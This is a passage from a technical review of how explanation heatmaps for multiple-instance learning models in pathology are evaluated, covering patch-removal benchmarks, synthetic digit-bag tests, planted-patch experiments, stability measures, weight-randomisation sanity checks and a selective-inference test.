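| Transformer model | TransMIL, described as a custom two-layer design | Transformer-based MIL in general, which may differ in part from the original TransMIL |
| Tasks | 4 classification | 4 classification, 2 regression, 4 survival |
| Slides | Correctly classified, at most 24,000 patches | All test slides |
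| Measure | AUPC, most relevant first | SRG, both orders |
| Summary | Mean for each task and model | Ranks and effect sizes averaged over many settings |

The second removal order can't explain the change by itself. A probability can't exceed 1, so the area under a curve with 101 points can't exceed 1.01 when the sum is divided by 100. If IG's most-relevant-first area is 0.99, its SRG can be at most 0.02. LRP's area of 0.24 on the same task allows an SRG of up to 0.77. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would remove this limit.

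Including misclassified slides doesn't explain it on its own either. Those slides could raise IG's average, but IG would still have failed on the correctly classified ones.

The new tasks are a more likely explanation for IG's TransMIL average in 2026, which covers ten datasets, only four of them for classification. IG was considerably worse than Single and LRP in classification, so it could still be doing badly on TransMIL classifiers while its regression and survival results raise the average. IG differed significantly from the random heatmap in all 60 settings, which rules out a tie with random but not a result worse than random, like the one for TP53 in 2024.

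The encoder may also have affected the results. Switching between UNI2 and Virchow2 made little difference, but both are large recent encoders, so we can infer little about CTransPath from that comparison.

The Transformer itself is another possible cause, perhaps for a numerical reason. Layer normalisation removes the scale of its input, so as IG moves from a bag of zeros towards the real slide, most of the change in the output may occur near the start of the path. If the integration steps miss that part, the scores will be wrong. Neither study tested this, but users can check whether their IG scores satisfy completeness. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

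The published results therefore give some support to the idea that the change in tasks explains the difference, but they don't show whether the encoder or the Transformer design contributed. Anyone who wants to use IG on a Transformer classifier should test it on that model first.

### Why additive MIL is missing

Neither study includes additive MIL in its comparison on real slides. Hense and colleagues left it out because additive explanations are faithful by design and because heatmaps from different models are difficult to compare without ground truth. The 2026 paper lists the omission among its limitations. It adds that methods applied after training are more versatile because they do not restrict the model's design, which may matter for accuracy.

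The second of the 2024 reasons is sound, though limited, because a model whose output changes more when patches are removed can get a higher SRG without better heatmaps.

But one could avoid this problem by training an additive model, applying Single, LRP and IG to that same model, and comparing their heatmaps with the model's own contributions. This would also show whether the contributions, which are faithful by design, remain faithful for predictions on smaller bags.

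For AttnMIL with a linear head, the LRP scores equal the additive contributions, as in the four-patch example. LRP's good results on AttnMIL are therefore indirect evidence that additive contributions rank patches well. They do not indicate whether the same holds for additive models with nonlinear heads, or whether a laboratory should choose an additive model.

The comparison also leaves out One-Removed, LIME, SHAP and MILLI, mostly because of the computation they need on large bags. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence that they perform poorly.

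### How independent the evidence is

The two studies come from largely the same researchers. Hense and Jamshidi Idaji share first authorship of both, and the 2024 paper introduced the version of LRP that the benchmark tests. Two of the benchmark's authors co-founded Aignostics, a company that develops AI for pathology, and a third works there. However, Single, the method with the best overall rank, comes from Early and colleagues, not from this group. The benchmark has since appeared in the journal *Medical Image Analysis*, and its code and all its datasets are public, so others could repeat the work.

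The 60 settings are also not fully independent. Nine of the ten datasets come from TCGA. Three of those nine use the same breast cancer collection, and the TP53 slides are also part of the lung subtype task. The ten datasets therefore cover about seven separate collections of tissue, each analysed with six or more combinations of encoder and model.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the comparison of Single, LRP and IG on slides. Other studies overlap with parts of it.

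*GCE-MIL*, from Tianjin University, supports the benchmark's finding that attention is often unfaithful. Keeping only the patches that attention selected lowered performance, and removing them barely changed the predictions.

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) tested the patch rankings of several MIL models on the lung subtype task. Deleting the 256 patches that TransMIL ranked highest lowered the probability of the true class by only 0.001, compared with 0.090 for MHIM-MIL. Applying the paper's own method, FOCI, to TransMIL produced a drop of 0.046, which suggests that a better ranking was available. But 256 patches may be a small part of a tumour, and the paper notes that a small drop can reflect saturation as well as a poor ranking. The study also compares different models, so it can't show which explanation method is best for any one of them.

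Vu and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for IG. Their test starts with a bag of patches from another class and replaces them with patches from the slide, highest scores first. A method does well if the model soon predicts the slide's true class. The table shows their accuracy-based measure for CLAM, a widely used attention-based MIL model:

| Slides | Random | Gradient | IG | Contrastive IG |
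|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node metastasis | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Clear cell kidney cancer | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Papillary kidney cancer | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Chromophobe kidney cancer | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

IG was no better than plain gradients, and for three of the cancer subtypes it was close to random. However, this version of IG used a baseline from another class and unsigned scores, unlike the benchmark's version. The encoder was ResNet-50, a general-purpose image network. Vu and colleagues also designed both the measure and the method that scored best, and they did not test LRP, Single or attention.

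The measure gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. Of the 36 steps listed, 28 insert at most 500 patches, and the other eight insert between 20% and 99% of the slide. If the steps count equally, a heatmap that corrects the prediction only after a fifth of a large slide has been inserted scores about 8/36, or 0.22. Contrastive IG scored 0.20 and 0.21, close to that value, so even the best method in the comparison probably did not identify a small set of patches that determines the prediction.

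*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares its own method, WaFR, with nine perturbation methods and several gradient-based ones on CAMELYON16 slides, using a MIL model called DSMIL. Some methods were hard to run on whole slides. A version of SHAP reached a design limit on 7 slides, and h-Shap, another perturbation method, reached its limit on time or forward passes on 14. The comparison covers only one task and one model, so it can't show whether the benchmark's advice holds for regression, survival or other architectures.

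Reviews add recommendations but no new measurements. Innani and colleagues recommend xMIL's version of LRP for scoring patches in MIL models but did not retest it. They still recommend attention overlays for a quick look at where a model focuses, provided someone checks the maps against expert annotations. They note that the field has no shared dataset or standard protocol for evaluating explanations, and they advise reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing any disagreement. For a MIL model, IG and Single would meet that advice with little programming, and a patch-removal test could then show which is more faithful to that model.

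## Testing on artificial bags whose answer is known

Artificial bags let researchers test whether a heatmap marks the right patches, which a patch-removal test can't show because it compares the heatmap with the model. Researchers choose the labelling rule themselves, so they know the correct score of every instance. They train a model on the bag labels alone, compute the heatmaps, and compare these with the correct scores.

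Most of these tests use MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Ilse and colleagues first turned these images into bags in 2018. Three later tasks have more demanding rules. Early and colleagues designed one of them, 4-Bags, and Hense and colleagues added the other two.

| Task | Rule | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | Class 1 if the bag has an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it has a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it has both, class 0 if it has neither | 8 and 9 each support two classes and refute the other two |
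| Pos-Neg | Class 1 if the bag has more different digits from 4, 6, 8 than from 5, 7, 9 | For class 1, +1 for 4, 6 and 8, and −1 for 5, 7 and 9 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Class 1 if the bag has two consecutive digits between 0 and 4 | For class 1, +1 for a digit whose neighbour is also in the bag |

All other digits score 0, and in the last two tasks the signs reverse for class 0. Because the correct scores are only −1, 0 or +1, these tests measure whether a method separates supporting, irrelevant and refuting digits, but not whether its scores have the right size.

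### One bag worked by hand

Suppose a 4-Bags bag contains an 8, a 9 and a 3, so its label is class 3. The correct scores are:

| Digit | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 8 supports classes 1 and 3, which require an 8, and refutes classes 0 and 2, which cannot contain an 8. The same reasoning applies to the 9.

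A perfect model would output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Single scores each digit by the model's prediction for that digit alone. It would give all three digits a score of 0 for class 3, because no single digit makes a bag class 3. One-Removed would correctly give the 8 and the 9 a score of +1 for class 3. But it would give the 8 a score of 0 for class 1, because the bag is not class 1 with or without the 8. Shapley values would have the correct sign in all twelve cells.

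Attention gives the instances in a bag one ranking for all four classes. In a similar bag, Early and colleagues found that attention picked out the 8 and the 9 as the key digits. Their method, MILLI, also showed that the 8 counted against class 2 and the 9 against class 1.

### NDCG@n and the results of Early and colleagues

Early and colleagues compared each ranking with the correct scores using the normalised discounted cumulative gain at $n$ (NDCG@n):

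$$\text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{rel}(i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is the correct score of the instance at rank $i$, so a refuting instance near the top lowers the result. If $n$ is the number of supporting instances, a perfect ranking scores 1. For class 3 in the bag above, $n$ is 2. The order 8, 9, 3 scores 1, the order 8, 3, 9 scores 1/1.63 = 0.61, and the order 3, 8, 9 scores 0.63/1.63 = 0.39.

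The researchers trained four types of MIL model ten times each. On the digits, MILLI averaged 0.94, while the scores built into the models averaged 0.63 (0.75 for attention, 0.72 for the instance predictions of a model called mi-Net, and 0.42 for a graph neural network).

On images of colon tissue, where a bag is positive if it contains at least one epithelial nucleus, MILLI averaged 0.79 and Single 0.82. The table shows the results for MI-Net, which pools the embeddings without attention.

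| Method | Digits, NDCG@n | Digits, AOPC-R | Colon, NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.72 | 0.138 | 0.82 |
| One-Removed | 0.81 | 0.187 | 0.70 |
| Combined | 0.78 | 0.184 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, random sampling | 0.81 | 0.186 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, guided sampling | 0.77 | 0.187 | 0.82 |
| LIME, random sampling | 0.83 | 0.189 | 0.70 |
| LIME, guided sampling | 0.76 | 0.189 | 0.69 |
| MILLI | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.75 |

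The colon patches do not interact, so Single loses no information by looking at them one at a time. About 27% of them are key instances, compared with 8% of the digits, so an average bag of 264 patches has about 73 key patches and a random half of it has about 36. Removing one key patch hardly changes the prediction when so many others remain, which is why One-Removed and the methods that sample large coalitions did badly. MILLI used small coalitions here, and the researchers suggest it fell behind guided SHAP because guided SHAP samples both small and large ones.

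The comparison slightly favours MILLI, because the researchers tuned its settings for each task, while Single has no settings to tune. The colon models were only 80% accurate, so some errors in the heatmaps may come from the models.

### Why the two measures disagreed

On the digits, AOPC-R, the patch-removal measure, hardly separated the methods, partly because, unlike NDCG@n, it gives no extra weight to the top places.

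The labelling rule may be another reason. In a bag of 30 digits with one 8 and one 9, removing the 8 is enough to make a perfect model stop predicting class 3. A ranking with the 8 first and the 9 last therefore has the same AOPC for class 3 as a perfect ranking, even though it misses the 9 and its NDCG@2 is only 0.61.

AOPC-R is also an unfair test of attention in this study. The researchers averaged it over all classes, and class probabilities always add up to 1. When a method ranks instances the same way for every class, any fall in one probability is matched by a rise in the others, so the average is zero apart from sampling noise, however well the ranking finds the key instances. For the attention-based model, attention had an AOPC-R of 0.002 on the digits and between 0.000 and 0.002 on four older MIL datasets, which looks no better than random but is what any ranking that ignores the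 class would get.

### AUPRC-2 and the results of xMIL

Hense and colleagues used a measure that gives equal weight to supporting and refuting instances. It is based on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Going down a ranking, *precision* is the share of the instances so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct instances found so far. The measure averages two such areas:

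$$\text{AUPRC-2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\text{AUPRC}(e_{\text{pos}}, s) + \text{AUPRC}(e_{\text{neg}}, -s)\Big)$$

The vector $s$ holds the heatmap scores, $e_{\text{pos}}$ marks the supporting instances, and $e_{\text{neg}}$ marks the refuting ones. The first term is high if supporting instances rank at the top, and the second is high if refuting instances rank at the bottom.

For class 2 in the bag above, the ideal order is 9, 3, 8, which scores 1. Attention might give the order 9, 8, 3. The 9 is first, so the first term is 1. The 8 is second from the bottom, so the second term is 1/2 and the AUPRC-2 is 0.75.

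The table gives the averages over 30 repetitions, with AttnMIL first and TransMIL second in each cell.

| Method | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| G×I | 0.72, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.44 | 0.63, 0.57 |
| IG | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.93, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.72 |
| Single | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.77 |
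| LRP | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.81 |

LRP was best in five of the six comparisons, and IG was slightly better in the other. The other rows need to be compared with the random row, because a random ranking scores higher when more instances count as correct. For example, attention's 0.60 on Adjacent Pairs is only 0.06 above random.

Single came within 0.02 of LRP on Pos-Neg, where a digit has the same correct score in every bag. It fell further behind on the other two tasks, where the correct score depends on context. Additive MIL's contributions scored 0.79, 0.68 and 0.71 on the three tasks, below LRP on either of the other models. The additive models had learned the tasks less well, so this doesn't show that reading contributions from a model is a poor method in itself.

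### What CAR-MIL adds

Chraki and colleagues repeated two of these tasks in 2026 and reported the result for supporting digits separately. Each cell shows the supporting-digit result first, then the AUPRC-2.

| Method | 4-Bags | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| AttnMIL, attention | 0.87, 0.53 | 0.77, 0.62 |
| AttnMIL, Single | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.79 |
| CAR-MIL, two attention maps | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.86, 0.85 |

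On 4-Bags, attention found supporting digits almost as well as Single did, but its AUPRC-2 was low because of the refuting digits. AUPRC-2 is the average of a supporting term and a refuting term, so the refuting term must have been about 0.19, which is worse than random. Attention gives high weights to refuting digits too, so reversing the ranking puts them last.

CAR-MIL avoids this by using its second, counterfactual map for the refuting digits. On 4-Bags, that accounts for its whole advantage over ordinary attention. On Adjacent Pairs it was also better at finding supporting digits, but it had learned the task better too, with a bag AUC of 0.94 against 0.86 for AttnMIL. The CAR-MIL study did not test LRP or IG on these bags. In the earlier study, LRP scored 0.91 on 4-Bags, about as good as CAR-MIL's 0.90.

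### Accurate models with poor attention

Results from one trained model may not be representative. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, trained attention models on bags of 250 instances and measured how well the attention weights separated key instances from the rest. The instances were random vectors, digits, or protein measurements of real breast cancer cells. To be positive, a bag had to contain one type of instance, both of two types, or one of two types but not both, depending on the rule.

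For each of the nine combinations of data and rule, the researchers chose the five most accurate model configurations and trained each 100 times. The average AUC for key instances ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. On the simplest task with random vectors, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, yet for one configuration the AUC differed by 0.74 between the best and worst runs. Bag accuracy therefore couldn't identify the runs with low AUC.

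Combining the attention of 20 models helped. On the hardest task, 69% of single models had poor attention, compared with 15% of combinations of models with different configurations. When the encoder is frozen, someone with only slide labels can feasibly train several models.

### Unit tests for the model

A heatmap can also fail an artificial test because the model learned the wrong rule. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) designed three *algorithmic unit tests* that check whether a model respects the rule it is supposed to learn.

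In the first test, every positive bag contains one to four positive instances. During training, every negative bag also contains a "poison" instance that is very easy to recognise. A model can therefore learn either the classical rule or a rule that calls a bag positive unless it contains poison. In the test data, the poison moves to the positive bags. This makes no difference to a model that follows the classical rule, but a model that relies on the poison gets every bag wrong. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

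The second test uses the same trap, but a positive bag must contain two types of instance. The third checks whether a model requires both types or merely counts instances. Its negative bags have one or two instances of one type in training and 35 to 40 in testing. The table gives the training AUC, then the test AUC.

| Model | One type | Two types, with poison | Two types, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
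| mi-Net | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.74, 0.50 |
| CausalMIL | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.60 |
| Attention pooling | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.48 |
| TransMIL | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

In the first test, attention pooling and TransMIL both learned to detect the poison. Such a model predicts "positive" for a positive training bag because the poison is absent, so no instance in the bag is responsible for the prediction. A heatmap that marked the positive instances would match the known answer but misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

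Raff and Holt conclude that models which fail the first test should not be used where the classical rule matters. This seems too strict for much of pathology, because tissue that counts against a class may be valid evidence when predicting a mutation or survival. The test also shows only that a model can learn the wrong rule when that rule is easier to learn. Passing proves little too, since one older method that ignores the classical rule by design passed.

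### Planting patches in real slides

The same idea works with tissue. A laboratory can insert known patches into real negative slides, train a model on the resulting labels and score the heatmaps:

1. Collect negative slides and a separate pool of patches with known content, such as annotated tumour. Keep each patient's tissue in only one of the training, validation and test sets.
2. Fix the rule and the correct scores before training. Start with one type of patch, then require two types together, then add a type that cancels the first.
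3. Insert the patches at random positions in the sequence. If they always came last, MambaMIL could learn their position.
4. Insert the same number of harmless patches, from the same hospitals and scanners, into the negative bags. Otherwise the model could detect foreign tissue by its staining.
5. Vary the number of planted patches, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 per slide.
6. Train the model with the encoder and settings intended for the real task.
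7. Check the rule on test bags by swapping planted patches for harmless ones. The prediction should change exactly when the rule requires it.
8. Compute the AUPRC-2 for each heatmap, along with the random baseline and the SRG.

Step 5 can conflict with sampling patches during training. If training uses 2,048 randomly chosen patches from a slide of 10,000, a single planted patch is missing from about 80% of the training bags, which then have the wrong label. With ten planted patches, about 10% of the bags contain none of them.

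The SRG in the last step helps to show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. If a heatmap has a high SRG but a low AUPRC-2, the model has probably learned something other than the planted rule. If both are low for a model that passed step 7, the fault is more likely in the explanation method.

The closest published work on slides is the blue-square experiment by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, who also tested trained models by adding or removing annotated tumour patches. With the tumour removed, the models using CTransPath or Virchow2 correctly classified 92% of the slides as negative, compared with 73% for the model using UNI. Models trained on the same slides can therefore rely on different tissue, so step 6 uses the encoder from the real task.

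Other studies used methods that could be reused in such tests. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) varied the share of positive digits. It also trained models on bags with two kinds of positive digit, then tested them on bags with only one kind, which reveals whether a model has learned only the easier kind. Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, generated tissue images with chosen changes in shape, arrangement or appearance, and checked that the changes were visible before using the images to probe models. Such images could serve as planted patches that differ in one known feature. *SCALE* (2026) edited a growing share of the patches in 134 real slides, re-encoded them and recorded how the predictions changed.

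### How far the results carry over

High accuracy on an artificial task doesn't prove that the model learned the intended rule. To make each Adjacent Pairs bag, Hense and colleagues gave each digit a 50% chance of being available, then drew 30 images from the available digits. A bag with many different digits between 0 and 4 is therefore likely to contain a consecutive pair. A model that only counted how many of these digits were present would have an AUC of about 0.92, the same as TransMIL's average on this task.

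For a model that counts, a 4 is evidence for class 1 even if the bag has no 3, but the correct score for the 4 in such a bag is 0. A heatmap that faithfully showed this evidence would lose points. The results on Adjacent Pairs may therefore understate how well some methods explain the models.

Knowing the best possible accuracy on a task helps to judge how much a model has learned. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) built a task in which neighbouring instances matter and calculated the best achievable performance exactly. Even models designed to use context fell short of that level after training on 10,000 bags.

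Digits are also much simpler than tissue. An 8 is the same digit whatever else is in the bag, while some tissue patches are ambiguous without their surroundings. The digit bags are also small, with about 30 instances, while a slide can have 10,000. Planted patches look like real tissue but lose their surroundings, so they can't reproduce the gradual changes around a real tumour.

IG applied to TransMIL scored between 0.72 and 0.82 on all three digit tasks, well above random, but it was close to useless on real slides in the same study.

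## Checking that a heatmap is stable and not due to chance

Results on artificial bags may not carry over to real slides, so it makes sense to check a heatmap on the real model and slides too. Even without patch labels or pathologists, one can test whether the heatmap stays similar when the explanation method is rerun or the model is retrained, whether it depends on what the model learned, and whether the highlighted patches differ from normal tissue by more than chance.

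### Repeating the explanation on one model

The quickest check is to keep the trained model fixed and compute the heatmap twice. Attention, additive contributions, G×I, LRP, Single, One-Removed, and IG with a fixed baseline involve no random choices, so their two heatmaps should match except for rounding. If they don't, someone has probably left on a training setting, such as random patch sampling.

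LIME, SHAP and MILLI sample coalitions at random, so their heatmaps vary between runs. Suppose the rank correlation is 0.60 between two runs on the same model and 0.55 between heatmaps from two separately trained models. Most of the disagreement between the two models' heatmaps then comes from sampling, and using more coalitions should reduce it. If the correlations were 0.98 and 0.55, more coalitions would not help, because the disagreement would come from differences between the models.

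Two models with different heatmaps may still use the same tissue, because the explanation method can exaggerate a small difference between them. To check, one can remove each heatmap's top patches from the slide, one set at a time, and run both models on what remains. If each model reacts mainly when its own top patches are removed, the models rely on different tissue. If both models react equally to either removal, the heatmaps differ more than the models do.

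### Retraining the model

Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2015), in *Label stability in multiple instance learning*, proposed a way to measure how far instance labels change when the training data change slightly. For two trained classifiers, let $n_{11}$ be the number of instances that both mark as positive, $n_{00}$ the number that both mark as negative, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that only the first or only the second marks as positive. The two measures are

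$$S = \frac{n_{00}+n_{11}}{n_{00}+n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}}, \qquad S_+ = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}}$$

$S$ is the share of instances on which the classifiers agree. $S_+$ leaves out the instances that both classify as negative, which matters when positives are rare. Suppose two heatmaps each mark 1,000 of a slide's 10,000 patches at random. They share about 100, so $S$ is 0.82 even though the heatmaps are unrelated, while $S_+$ is 0.05.

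The researchers used five datasets:

| Dataset | Bag | Instance | Bags | Instances per bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | Molecule | One of its shapes | 92 | 2 to 40 |
| Musk 2 | Molecule | One of its shapes | 102 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Breast | Image of breast tumour tissue | Patch | 58 | 21 to 40 |
| Messidor | Photograph of a retina | Patch | 1,200 | 8 to 12 |
| COPD | CT scan of a lung | Small cube of tissue | 462 | 50 |

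They trained each of eight MIL classifiers ten times, each time on a random 80% of the training bags, and compared every pair of runs. For the MILES classifier on the COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) data, the pairwise values average about 0.67 for $S$ and 0.37 for $S_+$. But one run had an $S_+$ of 0.3 or less with seven of the others and 0.8 with an eighth, so the whole table of pairs is worth looking at, not just the average.

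All ten runs correctly classified one patient's scan as diseased, but they located the disease in different places. Of four regions with visible emphysema (damaged lung tissue), one was positive in eight runs, two were each positive in about half the runs, and the last was positive in only one run.

The classifier that was most accurate on bags was often not the most stable on instances. MILES could be accurate but unstable, which Cheplygina and colleagues attribute to it learning to classify bags first and deriving the instance labels afterwards. miSVM, which learns an instance classifier directly, offered a better compromise between accuracy and stability. They suggest plotting bag AUC against $S_+$ and choosing among the classifiers that no other classifier beats on both. On the COPD data, a classifier chosen this way on the validation set would also have been a good choice on the test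 set.

These classifiers are older than AttnMIL, but the measures work for any heatmap once you set how many patches count as marked, such as the top 10%. A rank correlation needs no cutoff, but it gives the patches nobody looks at as much weight as the rest. Five training runs give ten pairs to compare, enough to reveal serious instability.

### Evidence from newer models

Haab and colleagues found that equally accurate models differed greatly in their attention on artificial bags, which suggests that newer models have the same problem. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (Mammadov and colleagues, 2025) reports that slide-level results can also vary drastically with the learning rate and with the random seeds that set the starting weights and slide order. A retraining check should therefore vary the sample of slides and both seeds.

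Attention can be unstable even within one training run. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, compared the attention weights for the same slide after consecutive epochs (passes through the training data). If $\alpha_t$ is the list of weights after epoch $t$ and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two lists, their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\ln\frac{\alpha_{t,k}}{\bar\alpha_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k \alpha_{t+1,k}\ln\frac{\alpha_{t+1,k}}{\bar\alpha_k}$$

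The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap. Across four attention-based models and two slide datasets, the attention kept oscillating during training instead of settling, so the heatmap may depend on the epoch at which training stopped. Anyone who saves the model after each of the last few epochs can check this without further training. It is best to compare the patch rankings as well, because the JSD can be small even when the top patch changes. In the four-patch example, swapping the weights of patches A and B, 0.3 and 0.5, would give a JSD of only 0.025.

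To steady the attention, Ye and colleagues add a second copy of the attention module, the *anchor*, whose parameters are a moving average of the model's recent parameters. An extra loss term pulls the model's attention towards the anchor's. Adding the anchor to AttnMIL raised the F1 score on BRACS from 0.68 to 0.75 and made the attention steadier from epoch to epoch. This steadiness is partly to be expected, because the loss pulls the attention towards that of a moving average, which changes slowly. Ye and colleagues did not compare the attention of separately trained models, so two runs could still focus on different tissue.

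There is also some evidence of stable attention. Sehring, Dohmen and colleagues (2023) predicted molecular subtypes of a brain tumour in *Leveraging Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Meningioma Classification in Computational Histopathology*. The patches with the highest and lowest attention stayed fairly stable when the training patients changed. Stability seems to depend on the task and model, so one has to measure it each time.

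A conclusion drawn from many heatmaps may be more stable than any one of them. Heatmaps are known to vary between random seeds, but in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a study of ordinary image classifiers, a measure of shortcut use computed from many heatmaps remained stable. A researcher who concludes that the top patches are rich in lymphocytes should therefore count the lymphocytes in the top patches for each trained model, as well as comparing the heatmaps.

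When heatmaps from different training runs disagree, averaging them gives a more stable heatmap. But the average describes the models as a group, so if a laboratory uses only one of them, the average may not explain that model's predictions.

### Randomising the weights

Retrained models share their slides, encoder and design, so their heatmaps could agree for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output back to the input, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap barely changes, it cannot help anyone debug the model.

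On ordinary image classifiers, plain gradients passed the test of giving different heatmaps for a trained network and a random one. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same heatmap for both. Its heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the edges in the image, which an edge detector can do without any model.

For G×I and IG with signed scores, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute scores, the correlation stayed high and the bird in the image was still recognizable in the heatmap. Both methods multiply by the input, so large inputs get large scores whatever the weights are. In MIL, patches with large embeddings could stand out for the same reason, particularly in heatmaps of absolute scores like those of Vu and colleagues.

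LRP needs particular attention because it did so well in patch-removal tests. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that LRP heatmaps of images stayed similar even when much of the network was random, and concluded that they do not explain the prediction faithfully. That result is for pixels and different propagation rules, so it may not apply to MIL. In AttnMIL with a linear head, the LRP scores are the patches' contributions, which depend on all the trained parts. For TransMIL and MambaMIL, one would have to randomize the weights and check whether the heatmaps change.

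Published applications to MIL are hard to find. The closest is *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on an image classifier that gives a score to each patch, and found that random weights changed its heatmaps greatly. For AttnMIL, though, we can work out part of the answer from the formulas:

| Part given random weights | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction head | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
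| Attention module | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |

The attention weights do not depend on the head. If we reverse the sign of the head in the four-patch example, the patch outputs become −4, 1, −3 and 0 and the slide's logit becomes −1.0, but the attention heatmap stays the same. Single ignores the attention weights, so changing them does not change its heatmap.

In MIL, the encoder normally stays frozen, so the test should randomise only the parts trained on the slide labels. The encoder's embeddings already separate tissue types, and even an untrained model will tend to give similar patches similar scores. Smooth, anatomically sensible regions are therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything. An untrained model may also rank tumour first or last by chance, so the test needs several random draws. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*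 (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the method used to generate the random weights.

The correlation between heatmaps from retrained models is a baseline for judging the correlation between heatmaps from trained and random models. If the first is 0.70 and the second is 0.60, most of the apparent stability comes from the slides and the embeddings. If the correlation between trained and random models is near zero, the stability comes from training.

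The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing this test as necessary for any explanation method, but it is not sufficient, because a heatmap of random scores passes perfectly.

### Shuffling the slide labels

The second test shuffles the labels among the training slides, which removes any real link between slide and label, and trains a new model on them. The new model's heatmaps on the test slides are then compared with the original model's. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on images of handwritten digits, training until the model fitted over 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising the images. Its G×I and IG heatmaps still showed the outlines of the digits, and an analyst could have mistaken them for genuine explanations.

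A MIL model can memorise the labels of a few hundred slides, even when they are shuffled, perhaps by finding an unusual patch on each slide. If the original heatmap looks much like the one from a model trained on shuffled labels, it may be marking tissue that is distinctive but unrelated to the true label.

Sehring and colleagues' study contains something close to a natural version of this test. For two pairs of tumour subtypes, the model worked well and its high-attention patches were concentrated in areas that a neuropathologist had marked as representative. For the third pair, the model's AUC was only 0.58, and its high-attention patches were no longer concentrated in those areas.

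### Testing a patch against normal tissue

High attention can fall on normal tissue, as the negative slides in *DTFD-MIL* showed. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed a test of whether a high-attention patch differs from normal tissue by more than random variation. It needs no patch labels, because every patch on a tumour-free slide is normal. On CAMELYON16 it works as follows:

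1. Set aside some normal slides from training. Use one group to estimate the random variation $\sigma$ and to find the attention score that only 5% of normal patches exceed. Use another group as reference tissue.
2. On a test slide, select every patch whose attention score is above that threshold.
3. For each selected patch, find the three most similar reference patches and take the most central of them as its partner.
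4. Measure the distance between the patch $x$ and its partner $x'$, each described by $d$ numbers: $T = \lVert x - x' \rVert / (\sqrt2\,\sigma)$.
5. Compute the probability of a distance at least this large if the two patches differed only by random variation.

If both patches were fixed in advance, $T$ would follow a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and its upper tail would give the ordinary p-value. But both choices depended on the data. Picking a similar partner reduces the distance, which biases the p-value upward. Picking a patch for its high attention favours patches that look unusual by chance, which biases the p-value downward.

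*Selective inference* corrects for this by comparing $T$ only with distances that would have led to the same choices. The method moves the two patches closer together or further apart along the line between them and records the set $Z$ of distances at which the patch would still exceed the threshold and would still have the same partner. The p-value is then

$$p = P\big(\chi_d \ge T \;\big|\; \chi_d \in Z\big)$$

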